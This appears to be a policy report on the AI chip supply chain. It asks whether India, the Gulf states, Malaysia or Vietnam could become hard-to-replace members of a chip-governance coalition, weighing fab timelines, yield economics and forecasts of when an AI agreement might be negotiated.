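# Could India, the Gulf states and Southeast Asia become essential members of an AI chip coalition?

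## What does an AI chip coalition need from its members, and when is a supplier hard to replace?

Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors that only a few companies in a few states know how to make. Proposals to govern AI through its hardware rely on this concentration. A group of states that together controlled the supply could cap the number of chips, record where each one goes, or cut off a government that broke an agreement. "AI chip coalition" here means any such group. Pax Silica, a US-led declaration of December 2025 on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, deals with some of the same issues, but it is non-binding and does not require anyone to stop or track any shipments.

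India, the Gulf states, Malaysia and Vietnam all want a larger place in the chip industry. A coalition could hardly do without one of them if it supplied something that AI chips need and that nobody else could quickly provide. Otherwise, companies would still only package, test or use chips there, and the hardest-to-make parts would come from elsewhere. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how an AI chip is made and how much damage losing one country would do at each step.

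### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run large AI models, sold with high-bandwidth memory in the same package. Nvidia's B200 is one, and its supply chain is typical.

The AI chip supply chain begins with design. Nvidia, based in California, designs its chips but owns no factories to make them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia a similar share of new shipments, 65.5% in the last quarter of 2025, measured by peak speed relative to Nvidia's older H100 chip. Huawei, the only Chinese designer counted, had about 3%. Designers everywhere depend on specialised software to lay out their circuits, most of it from the American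 firms Synopsys and Cadence.

Nvidia needs a fab, a factory that makes circuits on silicon wafers, to turn its design into a chip. This step is called front-end manufacturing. A fab prints the circuit in layers using light, and the finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of these machines, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales that quarter, South Korea for 31%, China for 23% and the United States for 13%. The rest of Asia, which includes India, Malaysia and Vietnam, accounted for 1%. One quarter's sales can miss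 fabs that have yet to install their tools, but these shares give a fair idea of where companies are adding front-end capacity. Fabs also buy blank wafers, light-sensitive coatings and many chemicals, and Japanese firms such as Shin-Etsu are strong suppliers of these materials.

A node is a generation of chipmaking process, such as 90nm or 3nm; smaller numbers are newer and pack more transistors into the same area. The B200 and its rivals use nodes between 3nm and 5nm. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90% of the world's capacity at these advanced nodes, with a modelled range of 85% to 95%. This is the relevant figure for AI accelerators, though it slightly overstates Taiwan's own share because TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. Lower figures for TSMC cover broader markets. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*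 (2026) reports TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking revenue, which includes mature nodes (older processes, here 28nm and above, used for cars, power control and industrial chips). Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects 44% for 2026 on a wider definition of the industry.

A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data from ordinary memory, so designers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips, right beside it. South Korean firms dominate HBM production. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The leader may have changed since. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the brokerage Bernstein used Korean export statistics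 to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. A coalition has little reason to care which of the two is ahead, since both are South Korean. Between the first and second quarters, SK hynix lost 8 points of share and Samsung gained 12, but their combined share only moved from 79% to 83%.

The next step is advanced packaging, which joins several chips, such as processor and memory, so closely in one package that they work almost as a single chip. A thin layer called an interposer, often made of silicon, connects them. According to Epoch AI, virtually all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The trade publication DIGITIMES put world capacity for 2026 at 1.3 million wafers and classed 28% of it as "CoWoS-like". That label seems to cover rival packagers' equivalents. If it does, TSMC has about 72% of capacity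 at this step as well.

Advanced packaging is a demanding form of assembly and test, the back-end manufacturing work of cutting, packaging and checking finished chips. Chip companies often leave this work to contractors, the largest of which is Taiwan's ASE. Most of the testing machines come from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States. Malaysia and Vietnam enter the chip supply chain at this stage, and Malaysia may already be part of the supply chain for AI accelerators. Kwon reports that 22% of South Korea's HBM exports went there in September 2026. Export statistics don't show what happened to the memory on arrival, but HBM has to be packaged beside a processor to be useful, so either some of that packaging or the trade that supplies it now runs through Malaysia.

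The finished accelerators go into servers, and the servers go into data centres. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure measures ownership, not location, and an American company may keep its chips in Johor or Abu Dhabi. A hosting state is one that has AI data centres on its territory, whoever owns the chips.

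### Why a few states could be enough to begin with

Every accelerator goes through all of these steps, so whoever controls an entire step can stop everything after it. Stopping supply is therefore much easier than maintaining it, and a coalition needs different members for each.

To halt the world's supply of new high-end accelerators, a coalition needs to control nearly all of one production step. Taiwan could do this alone through wafers, and South Korea and the United States could do it together through HBM. The Netherlands could do it through EUV machines, but much more slowly, because the machines that fabs already have would keep working. A coalition that wants to refuse chips to others while its own members keep buying them needs every step inside. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds the key companies in the United States and four of its allies: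 Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It compares this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their export rules for nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on that group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

Monitoring also gets easier towards the start of the chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs that matter for AI chips at fewer than 20. There could be far more data centres to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. On Voronoi's figures, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone, enough to fill more than 170,000 clusters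 just above that size. Most chips go into far bigger clusters, but inspectors would still have to find them, whereas counting chips as they leave the packaging line would give inspectors a list of chips to start from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both chip production and data centres. If only one is possible, it favours tracking the chips, because a government could hide a data centre or spread one training run over several.

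The states outside the five are still relevant as hosts. Inspectors can read the serial numbers in a server hall only if the local government lets them into the country. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement methods, covers chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls, but excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions such as this one from its scope.

A small coalition also encourages people to get around its controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that controls reward smuggling, developing algorithms that need less computing power, and building domestic supply chains. China is the obvious place to look for such supply chains. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, had 5.4% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in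 Q2* (2026). Its memory maker CXMT had 9% of the DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Both figures cover chips of every kind, so they overstate what China can produce at the level of the B200.

Papers disagree about how long the concentration will last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the political window for this sort of governance "will not remain open indefinitely", while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects little change for the foreseeable future because the chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. The evidence from 2026 supports the second view, with TSMC's foundry share at a record. New fabs in new countries are one thing that could change the concentration, and they would either weaken the original five or add a sixth.

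### Four tests of a supplier

A state is hard to replace as a supplier if it has the power to withdraw and its withdrawal would substantially reduce AI chip output for longer than stockpiles and rival suppliers could cover.

**Share** is the fraction of an input needed for AI accelerators that comes from a given state. Total chip output is too broad a measure, because a country could make a tenth of the world's chips and none of the kind that goes into a B200. Share also has to be counted by state rather than by company. The memory figures show that SK hynix is easier to replace than South Korea, because the company best placed to replace it is Samsung, which is also South Korean.

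**Replacement time** is how long other producers would need to make up the supply if one supplier withdrew. It can be much shorter than the time the supplier itself took to get started. A newcomer may spend many years learning a process that established rivals could expand in one or two, which would leave it with little leverage. Construction time and yield (the proportion of working chips on a wafer) account for much of the delay in a fab. Packaging capacity seems to grow faster. TSMC raised its CoWoS packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, taking the midpoints of the ranges that Epoch AI uses, and by March 2026 it had set a target of 125,000, according to Zeng. TSMC already knew the process and had ample money and waiting customers, so its pace is closer to a best case than to an average.

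Even skilled rivals can take longer to replace a supplier if they have to wait for equipment. IBTimes Australia reports that ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output for 2027 and 2028, and that some customers already want to discuss 2029 and 2030. A chipmaker replacing a lost fab cluster would also have to wait, unless ASML or its government gave it priority.

**Stocks.** Chips already in production provide some protection against losing a supplier. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator ships about ten weeks after its wafer is finished and about eight weeks after packaging starts. If the fabs stopped, new accelerators would keep coming out for a couple of months. If packaging stopped, the half-finished chips would be useless until another supplier could package them, so the same stock gives less protection against a loss later in the supply chain.

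Beyond the pipeline, stocks look thin. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost, and only $8.8 billion of it was finished goods. Epoch AI also cites a Reuters report of about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, intended for China. If an H200 counts as one H100 equivalent, as Epoch assumes, that stock equals about three weeks of Nvidia's shipments at that quarter's rate.

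**Power to withdraw** depends on whether the host government can stop the flow or the decision really lies with a foreign owner, toolmaker or licensor. Most governments can close a port, but if a foreign company owns the plant, it keeps the know-how, the customers and usually several other plants, one of which it can expand. The host would then have shut its own factory and made its supply quicker to replace.

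The opposite problem is that others may be able to stop the plant without asking the host. Advanced machines need service and upgrades long after delivery, and ASML earned €3.29 billion from its installed machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Many newcomers will also rely on a technology licence, under which an established chipmaker transfers its process recipes but can decline to pass on the next generation. The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made chips because American technology went into making them. A coalition that already includes the United States and the governments of the toolmaker and the licensor may be able to shut down such a plant without the host's cooperation, though it would still prefer to have it.

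Taiwan also depends on Dutch machines, so no state fully controls its own production, and the test does not require it to. A state passes if it can decide for itself to withhold supply, and if the rest of the world would then lose something that the owner or licensor could not quickly supply from elsewhere.

### A rough measure of lost output

The first three tests combine into a simple number. The formula is this reference's own illustration, not an established index:

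*lost output in years = share × (replacement time − stocks)*

In this formula, "stocks" means how long existing stocks could fill the gap the supplier leaves. All times are in years. The loss is measured in years of world AI chip output at the rate before the withdrawal, and it is zero if stocks last longer than replacement takes. The fourth test has a yes or no answer and is not part of the formula.

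Suppose a hypothetical site does 10% of the world's advanced packaging for accelerators, rivals would need 18 months to replace it, and there are 3 months of stock. If it closed, the world would lose 0.10 × (1.5 − 0.25) = 0.125 years of output, or about six and a half weeks' worth, spread over 15 months. Buyers would complain and pay more, but no government would rethink its AI policy.

Now take an invented cluster of fabs with 90% of the advanced wafers, 4 years to replace, and the same 3 months of stock. The loss is 0.90 × (4 − 0.25) = 3.375 years, or about 3.4. That is 27 times the first figure: nine times from the larger share and three times from the longer gap. (The stock is the same only in months. To cover a 90% supplier for a quarter of a year takes nine times as many wafers as to cover a 10% one.)

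In the formula, being hard to copy cannot make up for a small share. If the packaging site had a 10% share and rivals needed ten years to copy its work, the loss would still be just under one year of output. A state that hopes to become essential therefore has to win a large share of some production step, not just host a single plant that is hard to copy.

These estimates are too high in one respect, because the formula assumes that rivals supply nothing until they replace all the lost supply at once. In practice, rivals would increase supply gradually. If they did so at a steady rate, the average shortfall would be half as large, and the losses would fall to 0.05 years for the packaging site and about 1.6 years for the fabs. The loss from the fabs would still be larger, and the ratio between the two would rise slightly, but 3.4 years is better read as an upper limit.

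Substitution between customers could lower it further, much more at some steps than at others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. The rest of those wafers went into other products, such as phones and PCs. Losing memory or packaging would therefore reduce AI chip output almost one for one, whereas after a loss of wafers AI companies could try to outbid other buyers for what remained. The tenth of advanced wafer capacity outside TSMC is close to the 12% that AI chips needed in 2025, but it would not be available to them for some time. A design made for TSMC's process needs substantial rework before another fab can produce it, the other fabs have their own customers, and AI's demand for wafers is growing. Even so, the formula is wrong to treat the loss of 10%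 of packaging and 10% of wafers as equally serious, since on 2025's figures losing the packaging would be worse.

This account leaves out prices. Scarcity would raise them, so the remaining chips would probably go to the richest buyers, and rivals would have a strong reason to expand faster than they had planned.

The formula also omits retaliation, which may matter more. A state that withheld packaging could lose its supply of memory, servicing for its machines, access to accelerators or an export market for unrelated goods. The formula measures the damage a state could do to others, but the credibility of its threat depends on the damage it would suffer in return. For a small exporter with foreign-owned plants, that damage could easily be larger.

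The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, about 70% of capacity at any moment is less than a year old, so losing a year of chip production sets AI development back much more than the same loss would set back a slow-growing industry. But chips already in data centres keep running if a supplier withdraws. The withdrawal only slows the growth of computing power, and anyone who wants to affect the existing chips has to deal with the states where they are located.

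### Three reasons to want a member

Supplying something essential is only one reason to want a state in a coalition, and the four tests and the formula apply only to that reason. A coalition wants such a state to control its exports, which means promising to ship to members and to stop shipping to a government that breaks the rules.

A coalition may also need a state because it hosts computing power. The coalition then needs the state's government to admit inspectors, provide records of who uses the chips, and be willing to switch a cluster off. Washington has some influence over machines abroad that American companies own, but only the host state controls physical access, the police and the power supply. A good deal of computing power is, or soon will be, in projects that governments outside the United States have encouraged. Nvidia calls these projects "sovereign AI". Epoch AI notes that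 they made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and that companies rather than states appear to own most of them.

The third reason is the harm a state could do from outside the coalition. It might let smugglers re-export accelerators, package chips for a designer under sanctions, or rent computing power to anyone who paid. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls the extreme case a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and predicts that the chip-producing states will not tolerate one. The harm depends on how short of chips the outsiders are, so a state could matter without a large share of world supply. Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, on Voronoi's figures. A state without a fab could have given outsiders as much computing power by letting through less than 5% of what Nvidia shipped in the same three months.

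## How long does a new chipmaker need, and how long might an AI agreement wait?

A state that fails the four tests today could pass them later, but only if its new plants reach volume production before governments settle the terms of a coalition. The plants' timing is easier to predict than the governments'. An experienced company needs roughly three to five years to take a new fab from groundbreaking to full output, and a newcomer usually needs longer. Forecasts for the arrival of the AI systems that an agreement would govern range from 2028 to about 2050, depending on the forecaster and the definition of advanced AI.

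### From announcement to full output

An announced fab may already be equipped or may exist only as a plan. OECD's *The chip landscape* counts 1,433 fabs worldwide, with 54 planned, 53 under construction and the rest in production. A "planned" fab may break ground next quarter or in more than five years, and the OECD warns that companies delay, shrink or cancel such projects. A fab counts as "in production" from first silicon, when the first wafers go through the whole process to check the equipment, so it can have that status long before it supplies many chips.

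Investors have to commit the money for a new fab years before its first sale, so they usually want to see a technology licence, some customers and a subsidy beforehand. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, puts the cost of a large modern one at over $20 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest. Only $4–6 billion of that pays for the building, and most of the rest goes on machines.

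Construction is the best-documented stage. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days and Southeast Asia slowest at 781. Exyte's figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, also include permits and design. They are 19 months for Taiwan, 23 for Singapore and Malaysia, 34 for Europe and 38 for the United States. The two sources differ on Southeast Asia, probably because VerWey averages three decades while Exyte describes recent practice. On Exyte's figures, builders in the region no longer hold projects back.

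The site can still hold a new chipmaker back. VerWey cites estimates that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and it also needs uninterrupted power. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, chip factories there stopped for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost over $270 million.

A large fab also needs about 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections to power, gases, chemicals and other services. The most complex machines can take two years to deliver and another year to qualify, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Eyes Weekly Comeback As Elon Musk Touts Terafab's Colossal Scale*. A company that waits for the building before ordering them loses a year or more.

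Meanwhile, engineers transfer the manufacturing process. A technology licence gives the newcomer a recipe with hundreds of steps, but engineers have to adjust it for the new plant because it was tuned on different machines in another building. Licensors often send their own staff to help. A company without a licence has to develop the recipe itself, which can take longer than all the other work combined.

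A new chipmaker must then win customers' trust. The fab makes trial batches for customers to test, a stage called risk production because the process is not yet fully proven. At the most advanced nodes, risk production begins about a year before volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). Customers may take longer to trust a new chipmaker than to test its chips. In Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026), an executive considering Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, told Reuters that his company could not simply switch its orders from TSMC. "If it didn't work out, we couldn't go back," he said.

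The last stage is the ramp, when the fab adds machines and raises its yield until it reaches full output. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told investors in April 2026 that if everything goes well, a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp. udn's *特斯拉計畫自建晶圓廠 魏哲家：晶圓代工沒有捷徑* (2026) reports him saying there are no shortcuts. Wei was answering a question about a would-be competitor, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but his total of three to five years fits the other evidence.

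### Why newcomers start with small chips on old nodes

Yield decides whether a finished fab can sell anything at a profit. The simplest model assumes that defects land on a wafer at random and that a single defect ruins the chip it hits. If chips have area *A* and there are *D* defects per unit of area, the average chip has *A × D* defects. The Poisson distribution, which describes random events of this kind, then gives the share of chips with none:

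*Y = e^(−A×D)*

Each of the two processor dies inside a B200 measures about 8 cm². A power-control chip might measure 0.5 cm² or much less. The table compares the two in a new fab with 0.5 defects per cm² and in an experienced one with 0.1. Each chip count is the area of a standard 300mm wafer divided by the area of the chip, ignoring waste at the edges.

| Chip area | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
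|---|---|---|
| 8 cm² | 2% (about 2 good chips per wafer) | 45% (about 40) |
| 0.5 cm² | 78% (about 1,100) | 95% (about 1,350) |

With the small chip, the practised fab gets 22% more good chips from each wafer than the beginner. A subsidy or a loyal customer could cover that difference while the beginner learns. With the large chip, the practised fab gets more than 24 times as many, which is too large a gap for an ordinary subsidy to cover.

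Older nodes also help because *D* itself is lower. Mature processes have fewer steps and coarser features, so fewer specks of dust are big enough to matter, and toolmakers fixed most of the faults in the machines years ago. Starting with small chips at 28nm or above is sensible for a newcomer, but almost nothing in that market goes into an AI accelerator's processor.

The model underestimates how many large chips are usable. Real defects cluster, so several often fall on one chip and leave nearby chips intact, and accelerator designers include spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. The model can also overestimate the number of usable chips, because it covers only random defects. If the transistors are slightly wrong everywhere, every chip fails, whatever its size.

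TSMC's record suggests how fast the best chipmaker can improve. Tom's Hardware reports that the yield of a memory test chip on TSMC's 2nm process rose from over 50% in April 2023 to over 90% in May 2025. If the formula holds and the test chip stayed the same size, TSMC cut its defect density by about 85% in those two years. A newcomer has to make a similar cut of 80%, from 0.5 to 0.1 in the table, before it can sell large chips. TSMC took about two years even with decades of practice and its development fabs already running.

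### Singapore: what happens when little goes wrong

VisionPower Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (VSMC) had nearly every advantage a new chipmaker can have. Its owners are the Dutch chipmaker NXP and Vanguard International Semiconductor (VIS), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker in which TSMC holds about 19%. VIS already ran five older fabs in Taiwan and Singapore. VSMC's fab is in an established wafer-fab park, and TSMC licensed its process technology to the company.

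| Step | Date | Months after announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 5 June 2024 | 0 |
| Approvals, funding and TSMC licence in place | 4 September 2024 | 3 |
| Groundbreaking | 4 December 2024 | 6 |
| First machine moved in | 27 October 2025 | 17 |
| Opening, with a first sample lot made | 28 September 2026 | 28 |
| Volume production (planned) | First quarter of 2027 | 31–34 |
| Full output (planned) | 2029 | 55–67 |

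The first three dates come from the owners' notices. NXP (2024) gives the date of the announcement, NXP's *VSMC to begin construction of 300mm fab in second half of 2024* (2024) gives that of the licence, and NXP's *Initial production slated for 2027, expected output of 55,000 300mm wafers* (2024) gives that of the groundbreaking. VSMC's *First Tool Move-in Ceremony* (2025) gives the date the first machine was moved in, and The Straits Times' *Semiconductor firm VSMC opens first plant in Singapore, to create 1,600 jobs* reports the opening and the 2029 target. The Business Times' *VSMC斥资78亿美元在新加坡设芯片厂，押注"实体人工智能"需求* reports that the fab was in risk production when it opened, with volume production due in early 2027.

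The 663 days from groundbreaking to opening are close to VerWey's world average and well below his average for Southeast Asia. Reaching volume production will take between 758 and 847 days from groundbreaking, which is not fast. VSMC is the fast case mainly because it has kept to its timetable. Like VSMC's, fabs commonly open months before volume production starts. UMC, another Taiwanese contract chipmaker, opened a new fab in Singapore in April 2025 and planned to start volume production there only in 2026.

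Even VSMC has lowered its output forecast. In 2024 its owners expected the fab to make 55,000 wafers a month in 2029, but when it opened they expected 44,000, at the same cost of $7.8 billion. *VSMC Singapore fab fully booked as VIS weighs Fab 2* (Chen, 2026) reports that customers have already booked all of the fab's capacity, so weak demand doesn't explain the cut. VSMC found customers more easily than most newcomers would, because its owners had agreed that each would get a share of the output in proportion to its stake.

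The Business Times reports a yield of over 99% for the first samples. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because VSMC uses older processes, from 130nm to 40nm, and a 0.1 cm² chip would reach 99% at 0.1 defects per cm², the density of the practised fab in the table.

The 2024 announcement listed mixed-signal, power-management and analogue chips, but by the opening the list also included interposers, which do matter for AI. An interposer is larger than the processor it carries, but it consists mostly of coarse wiring, so an old process can make it at a good yield. A mature-node fab can therefore enter the accelerator supply chain without making processors. Under the tests in the previous section, such a supplier would still need a large share, and it could probably be replaced quickly because TSMC and others already know how to make interposers.

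### China: what happens to a latecomer

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) shows how long it takes to go further. It was founded in Shanghai in 2000 and hired many experienced engineers from Taiwan. It licensed a 45nm process from IBM in 2007, and twice paid to settle lawsuits in which TSMC accused it of stealing trade secrets. It also had a huge home market and shareholders tied to the Chinese state, and after 2014 China's national chip fund, the Big Fund, put more money into the company and its subsidiaries.

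SMIC began 28nm production in 2015, 15 years after its founding and about four years after TSMC did. It reached 14nm in late 2019, again about four years after TSMC's comparable process. By 2022 it was making 7nm-class chips. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found one in a bitcoin-mining machine. TSMC had begun 7nm production in 2018. After two decades, SMIC was following TSMC with a fairly steady lag but had not caught up.

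Export controls then made the next step much harder. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew the export licence in 2019 and the machine never arrived. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. SMIC made its 7nm chips with older machines by exposing some layers several times. Every extra exposure costs money and can introduce more defects, which raises *D* in the formula for the large chips that AI needs. Huawei has still built AI accelerators on this process, but the controls made them more expensive and harder to produce in quantity.

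The toughest export controls came after SMIC had reached 28nm, so they cannot be the main reason for its slow start. India, the Gulf states, Malaysia and Vietnam are far more likely than China to be allowed the best machines, and a technology licence can let a new company start at 28nm, which took SMIC 15 years to reach. But none of them has China's combination of engineers, customers and willingness to bear losses, so SMIC's six or seven years from 28nm to 7nm looks more like a good result than a poor one.

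### When might an agreement be made?

Short timelines come mostly from people who build AI. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI judged the first milestone by its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects something more demanding, an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. In May he put the chance of this at about 30% by 2027 and roughly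 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

Some of this confidence rests on a measured trend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that this horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The best model that METR evaluated in March 2026 had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Two more years at that rate would bring the horizon to between 650 and 1,000 hours, or four to six months of full-time work, by March 2028. This extrapolation could easily be wrong, not least because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) describes METR's measurements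 above 16 hours as unreliable.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports much later dates. In April and May it asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, expected it in 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts on the website Metaculus fall in between. In July its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and a "general AI system" in October 2032. The second question also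 requires a robot to assemble a model car.

These dates conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI could have its automated researcher in 2028 even if AI cannot do every occupation until 2050. The earlier milestones probably matter more for a coalition, since governments are likely to negotiate over systems that worry them, whether or not those systems can do every desk job. The slow forecasts still matter because they are the reason to think pressure for an agreement could build over decades.

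Some of that pressure became public in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 25 September, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according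 to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). None of these steps limits the supply of chips or gives any state a seat in a coalition, but they make talks within two years seem more plausible than they did a year ago.

### What a fab started now could do in time

Suppose a company announces a fab in December 2026 and matches VSMC at every step. It breaks ground in June 2027, moves in its first machine in April 2028 and makes its first samples in March 2029. Volume production starts in the third quarter of 2029, and full output follows between mid-2031 and mid-2032. For a first-time owner, running only a year or two behind this schedule would be a good result.

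If the fast forecasts are right, governments may negotiate by the end of 2028. Workers would still be installing machines in the new fab, so its host would have no chips from it to withhold. The host might get a promise of future membership, but the supply that mattered in the negotiations would come from plants that exist today or are already well advanced. India's delayed Dholera fab and the one Viettel is building in Vietnam are further along than this hypothetical fab, but at best they would be in early production of mature-node chips.

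If an agreement were made **between 2029 and 2032**, around the later Metaculus date, the fab would be somewhere between its first samples and full output. A first-time owner would probably still be increasing production in 2032. The fab would make power-control, sensor or car chips, and perhaps interposers. These products could make the state useful to a coalition and give it an industry to protect, but they would not give it a large share of anything that only AI accelerators need.

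Little would change between 2033 and 2035, when the fab would be full and its engineers might be working on a newer process. A home-grown supplier of AI processors becomes plausible only **after 2035**. A company that started volume production at 28nm in 2030 and then moved at SMIC's pace would reach 7nm in 2036 or 2037. Accelerators already use 3nm to 5nm processes, so the company would still be well behind unless a licensor agreed to transfer something newer. An established chipmaker could bring an advanced node to the country much sooner by building its own fab there, but it would keep the know-how, and the host would have trouble meeting the test of power to withdraw.

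The windows refer to when governments fix the terms, not necessarily to when a particular AI system arrives. Governments might act early because they see it coming, or late because something has gone wrong. An agreement signed in 2028 could still be in force in 2040. If it had slowed AI down by then, it would also have given new chipmakers the years they needed, and the members would have to bring them in or accept a source of chips outside their controls. A state that isn't needed at the signing can therefore still matter a good deal to whether the agreement lasts.

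### Could money or AI make it faster?

All of this assumes that building and learning will take about as long as they do now. They could go faster if somebody spent far more than usual or if AI did much of the engineering.

Japan is the best test of whether money can speed up a new chipmaker. Rapidus, founded in 2022, is trying to go straight to 2nm with technology from IBM, skipping the small, old chips on which beginners usually learn. The Japanese government has approved $15 billion of support. Rapidus opened a pilot line in April 2025 and had working transistors three months later. IBM had roughly ten engineers on site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*, and Rapidus planned to go from 6,000 wafers a month to about 25,000 within a year of starting mass production.

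Rapidus then apparently ran into trouble. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the company had missed its summer deadline for making working cells of SRAM, the fast memory inside every processor, and was still struggling with dust in its cleanroom. udn's *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻* puts the delay at several months or more and adds that the company still aims to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Rapidus would not discuss technical details. According to DonanımHaber's *Japonya'nın 2 nm çip hedefi tehlikede*, a second-hand account, the same sources apparently think Rapidus could succeed several years late. If they are right, $15 billion was enough to build a fab and a pilot line quickly, but not to master the manufacturing process as fast. Even if Rapidus meets its target, it will have taken more than five years from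 its founding, in a country with many chip engineers and equipment makers.

Elon Musk is trying a more extreme version in Texas, where SpaceX and Tesla began work in October 2026 on Terafab, a complex for making, packaging and testing advanced chips. The first phase is to cost $16.8 billion, and NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* (2026) gives a possible total of $55–119 billion. Musk wants a first test chip from a research site in Austin around May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. He put "big error bars" on these dates, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects the project to take five to ten years.

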